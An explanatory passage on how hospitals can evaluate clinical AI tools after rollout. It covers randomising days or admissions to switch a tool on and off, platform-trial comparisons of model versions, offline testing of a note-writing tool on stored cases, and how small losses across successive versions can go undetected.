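After full rollout, a hospital can still switch a tool off for randomly chosen days, shifts or rooms. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes an English trial of chest X-ray software that randomised weekdays in blocks to AI triage or routine care. On AI days, the software prioritised X-rays with signs of possible lung cancer for immediate reporting. The investigators wanted to know whether this led to earlier diagnosis.

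Randomising by day suits X-ray prioritisation because the software finishes most of its work on an X-ray within hours. Randomising by day may still not separate the groups completely. If the software moves urgent X-rays up the queue on Tuesday, radiologists may report some of Tuesday's other X-rays on Wednesday, when the software is off, and delay Wednesday's patients. For ward alerts, randomising whole admissions works better, because a patient who stays a week would otherwise pass through several on and off periods.

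Random switching can precisely measure effects that appear quickly. It also controls for seasons, new guidelines and staff changes, because these affect on and off days alike. Like a rotating holdout, it cannot provide a comparison with staff who have never had the tool. Staff who are used to an alert may also take its absence as a sign that the patient is safe. They should know when it is off, even though this prevents blinding and may make them more watchful than usual.

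### Comparing new versions with old ones

Once care without any tool is unacceptable, a hospital can randomise patients to the current version or a new one. Fosset and colleagues propose borrowing the platform trial, in which a single protocol lets investigators add and drop treatments over time. Each new model version would join as another group, and old versions would leave. The hospital should compare patients assigned to a new version only with those assigned to the old one during the same months, so that unrelated changes over time do not bias the result.

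If every patient moves to the new version at once, analysts can only model what would have happened otherwise. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that starts in January and changes in June. The parametric g-formula simulates outcomes as if the January version had stayed in use, but nobody used that version after June, so the estimate depends on the statistical model being right about those months. Leaving a random tenth of patients on the old version would provide direct evidence of those outcomes.

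Differences between versions are usually too small to detect by comparing deaths. If a new version lowers mortality from 4.5% to 4.4%, the hospital system in the example would need about 22 years to detect the change, even with groups of equal size. Hospitals therefore have to rely on faster measures, such as how many alerts are false or how soon staff respond.

Much of this testing can take place before a new version reaches patients. Shah and colleagues ran every Hyperscribe version on the same 823 stored cases, 736 of them from real consultations, and scored the notes against criteria clinicians had written. Each case served as its own comparison, and nobody went without the tool. Clinicians spent 919 hours preparing the criteria, after which running and scoring a version cost about $3,600. The scores measure the quality of a note but cannot show whether a better note changes treatment.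 Repeated testing on the same cases can also favour changes that happen to suit those cases. The company that makes Hyperscribe led the evaluation.

Hospitals can also test one component of a service at a time. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* describes a study within the Control Tower trial that tests whether tower clinicians predict complications more accurately with machine-learning help than without it. This separates the contribution of the predictions from the contribution of the people using them, which the main trial could not do. However, the study measures the accuracy of clinicians' forecasts, not patients' outcomes.

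Comparing versions provides no unexposed records for retraining, because some version has influenced every patient's care. As a partial remedy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out patients a score based on expert opinion, without telling clinicians which patients these are. These patients' records would be free of the current model's influence, but they would still reflect care influenced by the experts' score.

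The hospital also gradually becomes less sure whether using the tool is better than having no tool. Suppose a trial showed that the first version lowered mortality by 0.5 points, and each of the next three versions is 0.2 points worse than the one before. An 11-month comparison with equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so it could easily miss each loss, but the three losses together would more than cancel the original benefit. Adding up the results of successive comparisons does not help much, because their errors accumulate too. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor makes such a decline easier to see. This requires that the supplier still supports the original and that changes in patients have not made it a poor standard.
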